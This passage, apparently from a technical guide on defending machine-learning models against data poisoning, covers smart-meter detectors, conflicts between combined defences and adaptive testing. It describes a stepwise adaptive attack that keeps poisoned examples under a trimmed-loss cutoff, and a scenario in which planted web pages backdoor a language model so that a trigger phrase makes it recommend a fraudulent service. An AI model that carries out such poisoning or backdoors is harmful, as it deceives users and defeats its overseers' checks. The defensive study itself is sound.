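If the familiar attack has a 30% chance and no other attack is possible, the robust loss has the best expected accuracy, 91.4%. But the attacker can switch to the adaptive attack, which reduces the robust model's accuracy to 75%. Under a worst-case criterion, the best option is the one with the highest minimum accuracy across its row, which is vetted data.

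Past attack rates can also be misleading. If a defence works well enough that attackers give up, the records will contain few attacks. The defence will then look not worth keeping in the break-even calculation, but the attacks may return if it is removed.

The worst-case criterion has drawbacks too. It would rank a model that scored 86% in every situation above the vetted-data option, even though that model would be five points worse on clean data and only one point better in the worst case. It also requires a limit on the attacker's budget, because an attacker who can replace the whole dataset defeats every option. One compromise is to set a minimum worst-case accuracy and choose the option with the highest clean accuracy among those that meet it. With a minimum of 78%, the choice is standard training, and with a minimum of 84%, it is vetted data.

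### Smart meters and the strength of the attack

Researchers working on electricity metering have tried to choose the loss function based on the expected strength of the attack. They studied a detector that monitors 200 household smart meters for falsified readings. The detector tracks the ratio of the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean of the readings, which is fairly stable in normal use. It adds up recent departures from the normal range and raises an alarm when the total crosses an upper or lower threshold. Because the detector learns these thresholds from past data, someone who falsifies readings during training can widen the gap between them and then steal more electricity without setting off an alarm.

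Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, assumed an attacker who controls some of the meters but doesn't know how the detector works. This attacker can alter readings but cannot add records, because the utility registers every meter and the time slots are fixed. They therefore thought that defences built to exclude planted records were a poor match for this threat.

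They simulated weak and strong poisoning and examined the resulting errors $s$ in the threshold fit. Under maximum likelihood, the loss to minimise is the negative logarithm of the error distribution's density:

- With weak poisoning, the large errors roughly followed a double-exponential distribution. Its logarithm falls in a straight line, which leads to the Huber loss.
- With strong poisoning, the errors had heavier tails. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee modelled them with a density proportional to $1/(1+s^2/\beta^2)$, where $\beta$ sets the scale. This leads to the Cauchy loss, a multiple of $\ln(1+s^2/\beta^2)$.

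If the Huber and Cauchy losses have the same threshold $\beta$ and behave alike for small errors, an error of $10\beta$ has about a tenth as much influence on training under Cauchy as under Huber.

The experiments did not fully support this rule. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh had earlier tested the same losses on the same three years of meter data in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*. In both studies, the Cauchy loss limited undetected theft at least as well as the Huber loss, even when the poisoning was weak. The earlier study also included an attacker with access to the utility's servers, and the ranking was the same.

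The main argument for the Huber loss was its effect on false alarms. The table gives the average number of days between false alarms. Quantile weighting reduces them by penalising a threshold more for being too low than for being too high.

| Loss used to learn the thresholds | Clean training data | Poisoned meters |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, quantile-weighted | 364 | 365 |
| Absolute error, quantile-weighted | 364 | 334 |
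| Huber, quantile-weighted | 364 | 314 |
| Cauchy, quantile-weighted | 45.5 | 115 |
| Huber, unweighted | 45.5 | 253 |
| Cauchy, unweighted | 45.5 | 104 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues assign a value of 364 when there is only one false alarm, so 364 is not a measured gap between false alarms. With the Cauchy loss, poisoning makes false alarms rarer, probably because it widens the thresholds.

Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee consider Cauchy more robust but recommend quantile-weighted Huber because poisoning is unlikely in any given year. With clean data, the Cauchy loss gives about eight false alarms a year and Huber gives one. At an assumed $300 per investigation, the seven extra alarms cost $2,100. In a poisoned year, Cauchy gives about two extra alarms, which cost $600. If it also prevents $9,000 of theft in such a year, its net gain is $8,400. Under the break-even formula, Cauchy is then worth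 using when the chance of poisoning exceeds $2{,}100/(2{,}100+8{,}400)$, or 20%.

### Combining defences

Two defences that work separately can fail when combined. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tested methods for proving ownership alongside adversarial training and differentially private training. One method, a backdoor watermark, trains the model to give preset answers to 100 unusual images so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. Another, radioactive data, faintly alters some training images so that the data's owner can tell whether someone trained a model on them.

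The table shows how each result changed when the two methods ran together.

| Combination | Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark with private training | Watermark images answered as planned | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% |
| Watermark with adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% |
| Radioactive data with adversarial training | Detection score | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 |

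The watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants, and private training limits the influence of unusual examples no matter who planted them. A company that screens its data for backdoors could also remove its own watermark.

Szyller and Asokan found no setting, even a weaker one, at which both methods in a conflicting pair worked well enough. Training on the watermark images without the privacy limits restored the watermark to 97%, 99% and 67% on the three datasets, but it is debatable whether the resulting model still counts as private.

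Their test for conflict compares a combination with each method used alone, so it can pass a combination that is useless in practice. Private training alone reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 38%. Adding radioactive data lowered it only to 35%, so the test classed the pair as compatible. A team should therefore also compare the combination with an undefended model.

With ten defences there are 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which makes testing every combination expensive. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a quick check, Def\Con, for two defences applied in a known order:

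1. Ask whether both act at the same stage: before, during or after training.
2. If they do, predict a conflict when the later defence changes the whole model or every training record. Otherwise predict none.
3. If they act at different stages, ask whether the earlier defence depends on a weakness, as a watermark depends on a backdoor. If not, predict no conflict.
4. If it does, predict a conflict when the later defence protects against that weakness.

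For example, the check predicts a conflict between adding a backdoor watermark and later pruning the network to remove backdoors, but none between removing suspicious records and then using private training, because the removal does not depend on a weakness.

On 30 combinations nobody had studied before, the check had a balanced accuracy of 86%. A simpler rule, which accepts two defences only if they act at different stages, scored 36%, worse than guessing. The check scored 90% on eight combinations from earlier work, but Duddu and colleagues had also used earlier work to design it, so the 86% is the better guide to its accuracy. The check does not account for the accuracy of the combined model. It also suits robust losses poorly, because it assumes that one defence follows the other, whereas a robust loss can replace cross-entropy inside private training.

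Duddu and colleagues also survey known interactions. Differential privacy and poisoning defences generally work well together because both reduce the influence of outliers. Poisoning defences can conflict with fairness because they may remove too many records from minority groups. Some researchers correct for this by adjusting outlier scores for group membership.

A defence can also make an unrelated risk worse. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for measuring such effects, cites evidence that adversarial training can increase privacy and fairness risks. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of these unintended interactions by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, suggests that overfitting and memorisation are the underlying causes. By that reasoning, a robust loss that reduces memorisation might make it harder to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, but also make the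 model less accurate on rare cases.

### Testing and monitoring

The usual rules for adaptive testing come from research on evasion. They include these recommendations from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*:

- State the threat model precisely, and assume the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Design an attack for this particular defence.
- Check that a larger budget never makes the attack less successful, and that an unlimited budget defeats the model.
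- Publish the code so that others can try to break the defence.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past the 13 defences mentioned earlier, although most of the papers proposing those defences had included an adaptive attack. They advise testers to identify the most important part of a defence and aim a simple attack at it.

The same rules can apply to poisoning. A basic adaptive attack on a trimmed loss might work as follows:

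1. Train the defended model and record the loss above which it drops examples.
2. Search for planted examples that cause the intended harm while keeping their own losses below that cutoff.
3. Retrain the model with the defence on and count how many planted examples survive.
4. Adjust the examples to the new cutoff and repeat.

If planting 5% of the data does less harm than planting 2%, the search for an attack has probably gone wrong, because the attacker could have made the extra examples harmless. A defence that withstands a good attack may still fail against a better one.

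Detectors need different measures because, as Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee point out, an attacker who knows the thresholds can always stay within them, so the detection rate is zero for any defence. They therefore measure how much harm the attacker can do without setting off an alarm. For example, lowering the readings of 120 meters by 100 watts each hides 288 kilowatt-hours a day. At their price of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, the utility loses $34.56 a day, or about $3,100 over 90 days.

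They also prefer the time between false alarms to a false alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, a detector that checks every second gives 864 false alarms a day, while one that checks hourly gives about one every four days.

After deployment, the team can regularly test the model on a small set of trusted examples to catch a general loss of accuracy. This test may miss a targeted attack. The team is more likely to find one by comparing each new model with the previous one and reviewing inputs on which their answers differ, but both checks can still miss a hidden trigger.

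### Three cases with different answers

**Medical images labelled by tired staff.** A hospital trains a model to flag chest X-rays that need urgent attention. The main harm is a missed illness, and the staff who label the images make more mistakes late in a shift. This threat model has no attacker, so the hospital can rule out backdoor defences and compare the remaining techniques by expected harm.

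Because the errors are systematic, shift records can help find them. Suppose staff labelled 7,000 images by day with an error rate of 1.4% and 3,000 at night with an error rate of 10%. Rechecking all the night images could find about 300 of the roughly 400 errors, compared with about 120 for a random 3,000 images. At one minute per image, the work takes 50 hours.

After this recheck, about 1% of the labels are still wrong. A mildly robust loss may reduce the effect of these errors, but the hospital should adopt it only if it improves results on a test set labelled by rested staff and doesn't lower the detection rate for rare illnesses. If tired staff label most subtle tumours as normal, a robust loss could discount the few correct labels, so the second reading matters more than the choice of loss.

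Suppose a security company retrains its malware classifier on files that anyone can submit. An attacker wants one family of malware to pass as harmless, and can submit many files and buy the product to test it. Clean-label poisoning may be enough for this, and the attacker can adapt by testing the product, so the company should use a worst-case criterion.

A trimmed loss is a poor choice here because the attacker can submit files that the model fits well. Closing the submission service would defeat its purpose. The company can instead adapt the partition ensemble to limit each account's influence. If a fixed rule assigns each *account*, instead of each example, to one classifier, an account can change at most one vote, however many files it submits.

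Suppose 700 of 1,000 classifiers call a file malicious and 300 call it harmless. An attacker with 199 accounts can change at most 199 votes, so the majority still calls the file malicious, 501 to 499. This protection depends on accounts being hard to obtain, so the company may have to verify them or wait before using files from new ones. The company also needs enough data to train 1,000 separate classifiers, or it will have to use fewer and accept smaller margins.

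The attacker can also alter the malware after training, so the company needs a separate defence against evasion. It should test that defence with changes that keep the malware working, rather than arbitrary changes to its bytes.

Suppose a company scrapes two million web pages to fine-tune a language model for its field. Some pages are badly written or out of date. Others could come from an attacker who wants the model to recommend a fraudulent service when a certain phrase appears. The attacker can publish pages or buy expired domains but doesn't know exactly which pages the company will collect.

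The attacker's limit here is a number of pages, perhaps a few hundred, which is too many for differential privacy to give a useful guarantee. Training hundreds of models and having them vote would usually take too much compute. Loss truncation might help with garbled text, but it could miss fluent planted pages.

Controlling the sources is a better first choice. If the attacker owns five domains with 50 relevant pages each, a limit of 20 pages per domain reduces the planted pages from 250 to 100. In the earlier pretraining experiments, 100 planted documents did not reliably create a backdoor, but that result does not establish a safe limit for a different model or for fine-tuning. The company should also keep a fixed copy of the collected pages, remove near-duplicates, review new domains, and ask its supplier how the original model was trained. Because a backdoor could survive these measures,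 the model should not be able to make payments or change customer accounts without a separate check.

### If the threat model is wrong

A serious objection to this procedure is that threat models are guesses. Nobody at the malware company knows how many accounts an attacker has, and a team may overlook a route into the data. Following a neat sequence of steps could then lead people to trust a wrong choice more than they should.

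Layering defences can help, because one layer may stop a threat that gets past another. If two filters each miss 20% of planted examples and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. But if both filters look for high losses, they may miss the same examples, and close to 20% will still get through. Using different filters is not always enough either, since the attacks on spam and review classifiers got past each of five different ones. A more useful second layer is something other than a filter, such as a limit on submissions per account or a human check before an important decision. It has its own drawbacks and needs the same check for conflicts.

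The team can also recheck the threat model whenever access changes. A new data supplier, a new group of annotators or a decision to retrain on user feedback should prompt a review. A published attack on the defence in use should also prompt one. Szyller and Asokan note that different companies may supply the data, train the model and deploy it, so a change by one can affect a defence used by another. For example, a data supplier that starts using radioactive data may not know that its customer relies on adversarial training.

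Regular reviews won't reveal a route that everyone has overlooked. To reduce that risk, the team can ask someone outside the project to trace a few training examples back to their origin and list everyone who could have changed them.
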